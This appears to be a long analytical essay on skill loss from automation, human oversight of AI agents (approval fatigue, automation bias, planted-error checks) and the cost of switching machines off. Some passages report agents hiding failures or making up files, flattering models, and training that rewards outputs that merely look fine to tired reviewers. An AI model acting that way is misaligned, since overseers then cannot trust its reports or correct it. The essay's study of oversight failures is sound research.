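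In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built their own AI tools for 55 science, engineering and mathematics classes with 7,200 students. *StudentBench* (2026) found that students learned material for the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, equally well from AI and human tutors.

A tutor that withholds answers can also go unused. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Over a school year they gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, about what Khan Academy produces without AI. Nearly everyone tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days. Even in sessions where they made a mistake, pupils usually didn't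 ask it for help. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how Khanmigo affects pupils who use it.

The main difference between the good and bad results is probably whether people still did the part of the work that they would later have to do alone. In Sierra Leone, pupils sought a direct answer in only 5% of their conversations with Gemini, and Gemini gave one in about 2% of its messages. People can still learn when they see complete answers, though. The customer-service workers saw them all day, but they still conducted the conversations, and a good reply to a common complaint can be reused, whereas the answer to one fraction problem doesn't help with the next.

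The effect of an AI also depends on what it replaces, since it can be better than a poor lesson but worse than solid practice. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so Gemini may have added explanations that pupils would not otherwise have had. In Turkey, the alternative was working through problems with notes and a textbook, which is good preparation for an exam on similar problems. None of these trials isolated a single cause. Even the guided tutor in Turkey differed from the chat window in two ways. It held back answers, and it had the correct ones.

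### Which skills are worth keeping

The harm from losing a skill to a machine depends on what else a person needs that skill for. Liu and colleagues point out that children need to understand fractions before they can learn algebra, even if a calculator could do every fraction for them. A loss that would be harmless to most adults, such as forgetting long division, can therefore be serious for a child who still has to build on the skill.

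The ability to check a machine's work may depend on human skill. In the Turkish trial, when pupils asked GPT-4 for an answer, it was wrong about half the time, and only someone who could do the mathematics could tell when. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the skill that suffered most was debugging, which is the skill people most need to catch an AI's mistakes.

The earlier example of a person paired with a machine that is right 90% of the time shows how much a loss of skill can reduce accuracy. The pair reached 93.6% because she settled 90% of their disagreements correctly. Suppose her skill fades, so that alone she is right 60% of the time instead of 70%, and she settles only 60% of disagreements correctly. The pair's accuracy then drops to 79.2%, which is worse than the machine's accuracy alone. If she stopped overruling the machine, accuracy would return to 90%, but nobody would be checking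 its answers.

Skills also matter if people need them when the machine stops. The 747 pilots may not need some of the skills they had lost. If aircraft no longer relied on radio beacons even as a backup, pilots could forget how to navigate by them without much loss. But they would still need to compare one altimeter with another, because any instrument can fail. When one altimeter lagged in the simulator, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it away from their assigned altitude, although a working one was in view across the cockpit.

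### Practice without the tool

Research on pilots suggests that occasional practice is enough to keep a well-learned hand-eye skill, but that reasoning skills need more frequent practice, however well people learned them. Licensing rules reflect this. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly in good weather without passengers, but one who hasn't flown for more than six months may not fly on instruments. These are minimum standards for people who have stopped flying, and they don't cover how often someone who flies every week with a computer should navigate without it.

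Practice also has to exercise the skill itself. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay sharp but left the flight director on and followed its guidance. Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains their skill at scanning instruments. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling readings during their airline's training handled the simulated faults no better than the others. The training may have repeated the same few faults, so that pilots learned those but not how to diagnose new ones. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis, and say there is good evidence that computer-based simulators can provide it. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, but are unsure whether people can stay attentive to a system that rarely fails.

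Regular work without the tool may not be enough. After AI arrived, the Polish doctors still did 648 of their 1,382 examinations without it, far more tool-free work than most remedies propose. If AI caused their detection rate to fall, this work did not prevent it. That makes sense if the problem was effort, because more of the same work gives doctors no new reason to concentrate. It might help more to tell them their own detection rates, or to have them commit to a judgement before the AI shows its own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest studying measures like the latter, which psychologists call cognitive forcing.

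Working without the tool can also cause harm. If AI does raise detection by eight percentage points, then for every hundred patients whom doctors examine without it for practice, about eight will leave with an undetected adenoma that AI would have helped find. Doctors could instead practise on recorded examinations, much as pilots practise in simulators, and programmers can practise on code that no customer will run.

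In education, less is lost by working without tools, and teachers can build such work into assessment. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week university probability course in which one group of students still handed in written homework but earned their marks in small tutorials. They had little reason to have an AI do the homework, since they would have to discuss the subject in person. These students learned more than others who took the usual course, with graded homework and advice not to use AI. But the usual course's weekly classes were optional, and students who skipped them spent less time on the subject, which may explain some of the difference. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a milder restriction with 334 university students. One group could use an AI tutor only after reading the textbook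 alone, and another could use it freely. Access to the tutor improved learning, and students did not read less because of it.

Contests and exams that forbid AI may also give people a reason to keep their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website that doesn't enforce any limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. A pattern of practice that the study associates with AI was correlated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those who had made it onto teams for two leading contests held without AI. The study attributes this difference to selection, because the people who qualify for these contests tend to use AI to add to their practice instead of replacing it. If so, it remains unclear whether the contests improve anyone else's habits.

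Testing people without the tool is useful even if it doesn't change their habits, because people are bad at noticing what they haven't learned. In the Turkish trial, pupils with the ordinary chat window did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. Pupils with the guided tutor thought it had improved their exam results, but it hadn't. People who decide for themselves when they need practice are therefore likely to start too late.

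## Can people supervise a machine that usually does better than they do?

When a machine does a job better than people can, its owners usually still want someone to watch it and step in if it goes wrong. That person needs skills that tend to fade, or never form, while the machine does the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that lost skill is only one of several reasons people supervise machines badly, and that some of the difficulties grow as the machine improves.

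### What automation leaves for people

Bainbridge wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that the engineers who design them see operators as slow and unreliable, so they automate everything they can. But engineers can only automate tasks they understand well enough to specify in advance. This leaves the harder tasks, such as diagnosing strange faults, to the same operators they considered unreliable.

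An operator who monitors an automated plant gets little practice at controlling it by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Someone who has spent years watching an automated plant may control it like a beginner. He also has to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted that the first generation of automated plants benefited from the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, which later operators would never have.

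Even a well-practiced operator needs to know what the process is doing right now. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm doesn't have time to do that.

Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An automatic alarm system therefore has to do the monitoring, and somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

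A company may install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the computer also decides faster and weighs more factors, she cannot check its decisions as they happen. She can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company thought wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Bainbridge's argument is strongest for second-by-second decisions. Given time, people can sometimes check work they could not have done, just as someone who cannot solve a sudoku can check a completed grid.

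### Losing track and going along

People who have been watching a machine are often slow to take over because they have lost track of what is going on. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from experts, and then made the system fail. People who had left the decisions entirely to the system understood the situation less well and were slower to decide for themselves.

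Seeing a machine fail can make people pay attention again, but perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six small programming tasks each, to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made the supplied tests fail in two, and contained an error that the tests missed in two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors. When they failed to fix one, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five 79% of the time.

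Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 when they had done one task with correct code in between. The second figure comes from just six people. Some errors were much harder to find than others, but the difference remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

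Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Unlike someone who has lost track, a person with automation bias may have that evidence in front of them. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts without checking. They made errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information to avoid them. The 747 pilots who followed a lagging altimeter while a working one was in view made a similar mistake.

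Going along with a machine that is usually right is reasonable, but an employer who pays someone to check the machine is wasting money if that person always agrees with it.

### Why a safer machine makes alarms less believable

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 2 of them harmful, and a reviewer flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. On average, she flags 1.8 harmful actions and 49.9 harmless ones, so only about 3.5% of the actions she flags are harmful. If 20 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, about 27% of those she flagged would be.

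| Harmful actions per 1,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% | 2 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3.5% | 0.2 |

In general, if a fraction p of actions is harmful and the reviewer flags a fraction d of harmful actions and f of harmless ones, then

share of alarms that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

As the machine gets safer, p shrinks and false alarms far outnumber real ones. The reviewer is as good as before, but whoever receives her alarms has much more reason to ignore them. To bring the share of alarms that are real back to 27%, she would have to cut her false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.5%.

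The safer machine is still the better choice in this example. Even if nobody reviewed its actions, only 2 harmful ones would get through, the same number as with the worse machine and a diligent reviewer. But its owners may count the reviewer as a working safeguard and so give the machine riskier jobs, where 2 harmful actions could do more damage than the original 20.

### What people do when an agent asks

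In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent damages the abilities needed to supervise it. Part of their case is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they are approving because an agent keeps asking for permission.

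Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless. If only 2 actions in 1,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8%. The company's test with planted commands is better evidence, because people clearly should have refused those commands, and testers caught fewer of them after many earlier requests.

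Many users avoid the requests altogether. Anthropic reported that 62% had at some point turned off the permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier study by the company, in which new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

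Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be a sensible use of attention, but it works only if people notice the problems, and people in the programming experiment missed most of the hidden errors. People also supervised complex tasks less. According to The Decoder, some form of human oversight covered 67% of agents' actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on simple ones.

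An agent's requests for approval are often hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not tell them enough. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is inside to run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. Sending a file to a colleague may be harmless unless the agent copied confidential records into it earlier.

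Developers also take shortcuts when they review finished work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They rarely watched agents at work, and four shortcuts were common in their reviews:

1. They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed it.
2. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
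3. They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
4. They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". Others were stricter, at least with software that many colleagues depended on, and one read and approved every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues consider the shortcuts necessary because there is more code than anyone can read. But the second shortcut failed in the programming experiment, where the code passed its tests and was still wrong.

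### Does oversight damage the overseer?

This evidence shows that people often supervise agents badly, but it is weaker support for the claim that supervising makes them worse at it. Anthropic's testers did worse as a session went on, but they may have been tired and able to recover after a night's sleep. Mitchell and colleagues base their claim of lasting damage partly on the study of Polish endoscopists and the MIT study of brain activity during essay writing, but neither study shows that anyone lost a skill. Other studies of skill give better reasons to expect harm, especially to people who are still learning.

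Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor oversight could make the agents worse. Developers often train AI models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how users react. If tired users approve whatever looks fine, their approvals reward agents for looking fine. Training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easier to skim, and users scrutinise the next version even less. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever training rewards approval and users approve without checking carefully.

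There is evidence for some parts of this loop. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily, and other research in which agents hid their failures, sometimes by making up files. They call the whole loop a potential one and do not show that it operates in any product. A developer could weaken the loop by having alert experts re-examine a sample of approved actions before using the approvals for training.

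### Helping people to review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes changes to the software and to the organisations that use it. An agent can ask people to record their own judgement before it shows its recommendation, or present a finished batch of related changes instead of dozens of separate requests. Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for volume. The person who approves an action should not profit from its approval. Managers can watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the work gets more complex, though Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the data.

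Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planting errors also helps when real errors are rare. If managers plant 18 errors alongside the 2 real ones in every 1,000 actions, about 27% of the reviewer's alarms will again point to an error, although most of those errors will be fake. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors avoid this problem if reviewers learn soon afterwards which ones were fake.

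Many of these remedies come from other kinds of work, and there is still little evidence of how well they help people supervise agents. Giving people better information has had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In the first, people and the agent got the wrong answer in ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The second compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of its steps, and the most with a list of the task's requirements and how the agent had handled each.

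The third study tested a new display that set out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The study had so few participants that a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so showing them more of the process may have added to their misplaced confidence.

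Another option is to reduce the number of requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off area in which the agent may act without asking, cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox protects users only if somebody has set its limits correctly. Users could also write rules in advance, such as requiring the agent always to ask before spending money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rules stopped less overreach than either approving each action or leaving it to an automated reviewer. Most of the actions that went too far had a person's explicit approval at the time.

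Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend that agents not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may just be tired of being asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that the only alternative to constant requests is often an automated reviewer that users can barely control.

Bainbridge's remedies include designing automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide it until it is too late. Where people must check decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where a process can fail within seconds, people are no use as a safeguard, so the response must be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they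 shouldn't build the process. She also thought that the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators so rarely have to act.

### Three replies

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents act instead of just returning results for someone to evaluate, and are changing faster than people can adapt. The programming experiment gives some support to each side. Experience with agents did not help people find hidden errors, but the proportion they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Practice with feedback may therefore help where ordinary use does not, although the gain came within a single session.

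The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that tools are necessary but say that a clearer display cannot make up for exhaustion or a lack of expertise, and the browser study supports them.

The third objection is that better-trained AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on future advances, and that training on users' preferences may reward the behaviour that weakens oversight. But they do not really answer a more modest version of the objection, which is that people may already be the wrong choice for checking individual actions. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, and testers blocked only 6 that the check allowed. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked by only about 0.6 percentage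 points. That is less than half the gain expected if the two made mistakes independently, because the testers mostly caught commands that the check also caught.

That result concerns plainly dangerous commands, and it doesn't show that software can judge whether a plan is what somebody wanted. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automated checks for matters that need no human judgement, so that people can save their attention for those that do. (Whether machines can also help people judge harder work is a separate question.)

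### What the law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing, but not most coding agents. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret, override or ignore the system's output, and stop the system safely. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

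The World Economic Forum article argues that rules can guarantee people the chance to intervene, but not the ability to tell when they need to. The law can require a stop button, for example, but it can't make anyone notice when to press it. Knowing about automation bias may not help much either, just as knowing that attention fades doesn't let people watch an unchanging screen all day.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, made a stronger criticism in 2022. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Such policies can do harm because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supposedly checks it. Green proposed that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to produce evidence that their form of oversight works and submit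 that evidence to public review. The EU's requirement that oversight be effective could serve the same purpose if regulators demand tests that use real overseers and include planted errors, but Green's criticism will fully apply if they only require that someone have the job title and a stop button.

### Who takes the blame

Ineffective overseers may still be useful to a company as people to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control over it, protecting the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, where public attention centred more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had left them poorly prepared.

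Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. They say an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to do so. These conditions also give a fair test of blame. A reviewer is at fault if she ignored a clear warning when she had the time, information and authority to stop a harmful action. She is much less at fault if she had to approve hundreds of unreadable commands in an afternoon, and the people who designed her job should then bear most of the blame.

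This test can be hard to apply from outside. During the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 children. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November 2026, press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The US military was using Palantir's Maven targeting system, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so the public did not know who had reviewed the target, how long they had to do so, or whether the warnings reached them.

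## When does a machine become too costly to switch off?

An overseer who notices a real danger in time and has a working stop button still has to decide whether stopping the machine is worth what people will lose. Pressing the button takes little knowledge of the machine, but nobody will do it lightly if an airline or a hospital can't work without the machine.

If stopping would prevent the harm completely, it is justified when the expected harm exceeds the cost of stopping:

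p × H > C

Stopping a machine is justified when p > C/H, where p is the chance of harm, H is its size and C is the cost of stopping, in the same units as H. If the harm would be 1,000 and stopping costs 10 because people have a good fallback, any chance of harm above 1% justifies stopping. If the fallback disappears and stopping costs 300, the chance must exceed 30%. A warning with a 10% chance of being right would have justified stopping the machine before, but now the owner would be right to ignore it. She still has the legal authority and a button to stop the machine, but she has lost much of her usable control.

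Only 3.5% of the alarms raised by the reviewer in the earlier example were real. If each real one meant a harm of 1,000, the expected harm per alarm would be 35, so her employer should act on all her alarms when stopping costs 10 and on none when it costs 300. Even if 27% were real, the expected harm would be 270, and he should still ignore them when stopping costs 300.

Stopping a machine may also come too late to prevent all the harm because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, other people and systems may already have acted on its output. If stopping has a cost C and prevents only a fraction r of the harm H, it is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds C/(rH). With a cost of 300 and a harm of 1,000, the threshold is 60% if half the harm is still preventable. If only a quarter is preventable, the threshold is 120%, so stopping would not be worthwhile even if the harm were certain.

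In practice, people rarely know p, and they disagree about how to compare lost sales with lost lives. Owners may also wait longer than they would if they followed the formula, because the losses from stopping tend to be immediate and easy to count, while the harm from continuing is open to dispute. But a pause of a few hours usually causes far smaller losses than permanent removal, and it gives people time to find out whether the warning was right.

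### How the cost grows

A machine becomes harder to switch off partly because the alternatives disappear. A company that moves to an automated system sells the old equipment and lets its staff go, as Klarna did before it had to recruit again. Then it connects other systems to the new one. A hospital might use an AI system to write up consultations, and later feed those notes into its billing software and then its pharmacy software. Each connection saves work, but switching off the note-taker would now delay bills and prescriptions too.

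Competition raises the cost further. A firm that stops using a machine may lose customers to rivals who keep it, and if the rivals' machines are just as dangerous, much of the harm will happen anyway. A firm may also bear all the cost of stopping but only some of the harm. Suppose stopping costs the firm 300 and would prevent a loss of 1,000, of which the firm would bear 400. The firm will want to be 75% sure that the loss would otherwise happen before it stops, although 30% would be enough for society.

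Users can also become attached to a machine. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Many users complained, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that April because the model flattered people too much, and that flattery may have been part of what users missed. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day, but given ChatGPT's size, that could have been several hundred thousand people.

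Economists call it lock-in when people stay with a technology because leaving has become too expensive, even if they would not choose it today. W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. If every new user makes a technology more useful to the next, a small early lead can grow until even a better rival can't displace it. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, though economists dispute whether any rival layout was much better. Lock-in can happen with good technologies as well as bad ones, but people would find it hard to leave if the technology turned out to be bad.

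In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is known as the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become expensive to change. Suppose a machine might cause harm costing 1,000, and stopping it in its first year costs 10. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above 1%, but the best estimate is 0.5%, so people keep the machine running. Ten years later, they know the chance is 20%, but stopping costs 300, which is worthwhile only if the chance is above 30%. Both decisions are reasonable given what people know at the time, and the machine is never stopped. Had they known about the 20% at the start, the expected harm would have been twenty times the cost of stopping.

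Collingridge's dilemma has exceptions. Governments ended nearly all production of CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, decades after refrigerators and spray cans had come to rely on them. Manufacturers had found substitutes, which made CFCs easier to give up. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, since nobody can foresee every harm.

### Losing a tool without warning

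Researchers can estimate the effects of switching off a tool by studying outages and bans, which serve as natural experiments because users don't choose when they lose access. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, examined trading in US shares during ChatGPT outages. Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, reports eight such outages in trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting from about 18 minutes to four hours. Trading volume dropped by roughly 10% of its average level. The drop began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. The drop was larger for companies that had just released news.

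A 10% drop in trading is surprisingly large for a product on sale for less than a year. But investors can trade less without losing wealth, and most lose little by trading two hours later. Cheng and colleagues also found that prices moved less during the outages, which fits with fewer people trading on fresh analysis.

Italy provided a longer test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban about four weeks later. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain over the first four working days. They found no overall change in output, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). In the first two days without ChatGPT, less experienced users were about 10% more likely to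 produce anything, and project owners accepted more of their work. An early version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), had reported a short-lived loss of productivity.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for four months. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, programmers' output there fell by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. Less experienced programmers lost the most output. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

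The longer period may explain some of the disagreement, because programmers can keep working for a few days on tasks they have already planned. Neither study measures the effect of losing AI altogether. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was still available, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in the use of Tor and in searches for VPNs, both of which can get round a block. Investors, who did not know that the ban would last only four weeks, seem to have expected worse. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse than those in less exposed firms.

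People have since come to use these tools far more. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes ten heavy users in South Korea who were asked to go without language models for four working days. They postponed or dropped some tasks and accepted lower standards in their reading and writing. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug". Several also felt that their work was their own again, and two found colleagues more helpful than the chatbot. But one student said she would not have taken part if a coding assignment had been due that week. Voluntary studies of withdrawal therefore tend to miss the people who would find it hardest.

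None of these people lost anything they needed for physical safety. A more serious case, which did not involve AI, began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the total by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the affected machines could not start properly, and staff had to repair many of them by hand, one at a time. Nearly all were running again after about ten days. Delta Air Lines cancelled some 7,000 flights over five days, while several rivals recovered much sooner. Researchers in San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals whose networks they could check, though most of the affected services were back within six hours. CrowdStrike disputed the study.

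Very few of the world's computers crashed, but the failure did disproportionate damage because some of them did jobs that nobody could do another way. The speed of recovery depended mainly on how many people could get to the machines.

### Stopping on purpose

The owner of a website might have to weigh the disruption of limiting access to it against the harm of leaving it open, a decision nobody has to make in an outage. Suppose the developers of the programming language behind the site released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, but word had leaked early and attackers might attack before the owner could install them. The owner could limit access until the fixes were in place. Readers would lose some access for a while, and perhaps no attack would come.

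When a harm has a 10% chance of happening, nine out of ten justified stops will look like false alarms afterwards, so an apparent false alarm does not show that the limits were unnecessary. The owner can act on an uncertain warning without much disruption because the stop is partial and brief, and a repair is already available.

The US Defense Department's 2026 attempt to stop using Anthropic's model Claude was much slower and more expensive. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the department insisted on the freedom to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Claude had been the first such model on the department's classified networks. *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because rival companies were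 "just behind" in specialised government uses. In early March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave itself six months to remove Claude.

A source close to Palantir, whose software brought Claude into classified networks, told Scientific American in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping one model for another is simple. The rest of the transition took longer. Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven, which contained workflows made with Claude Code. A contractor quoted in Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) estimated that approving a replacement system for military networks could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching large datasets with Excel. Others delayed the switch, and the head of IT at one federal agency planned to go slowly in case the government and Anthropic reconciled. Bloomberg Government's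 *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that even starting to move military operations in Iran off Claude would take more than a month.

The move then went faster than the contractor had feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in September, six months after the order, the department had moved about 90% of the classified work and expected to finish that month. Maven had switched months earlier. The figures come from Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to call the transition a success. He also said that users preferred the newer ChatGPT. Nobody has published a measure of how much work the department lost during the transition.

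The Pentagon always had the authority to choose another supplier. In August a judge struck down the wider blacklisting of Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026). The government won a separate case the next month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's difficulties were practical. If it had discovered during a war that Claude was giving dangerous advice, it could not have waited six months, and would have had to either keep using a faulty tool or use Excel instead.

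AI companies may rely on AI more than any of these users. Anthropic's leaders have said that Claude writes most of the company's code. If an engineer there produced ten times as much code with Claude as without it, losing Claude would cut her output by 90%. That figure would measure only how much her current work depends on Claude. Code volume is a poor measure of value, and it doesn't establish whether engineers could still do the work themselves. But Anthropic is also the company best placed to switch Claude off if it proves dangerous, and doing so would now disrupt its own engineering.

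### Keeping the cost down

A fallback is a tested way of doing a job when the usual machine is unavailable. Its value is easy to underestimate because in most years nobody needs it. Suppose an owner gets one warning a year, and each has a 10% chance of being right about a harm that would cost her $1,000. Without a fallback, stopping the machine costs $300, so she ignores the warning and loses an average of $100 a year. With a fallback, stopping costs $10, so she stops every time and loses $10 a year. The fallback is therefore worth up to $90 a year, even though nine out of ten stops are unnecessary. If the warnings were right only 0.5% of the time, she wouldn't stop even at a cost of $10, and the fallback would be useful only in ordinary breakdowns.

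Aircraft now navigate mainly by satellite, but the US Federal Aviation Administration is deliberately keeping a limited network of radio beacons as a fallback. It has been closing about a third of the country's roughly 900 beacons and keeping the rest so that an aircraft that loses its satellite signal will have a suitable airport within 100 nautical miles. This costs much less than keeping every beacon, but the saving is possible only because a lost crew needs somewhere to land, not a complete second network. The beacons are also useful only to pilots who can navigate with them, and most of the 747 pilots in the simulator study navigated badly once they lost the flight computer.

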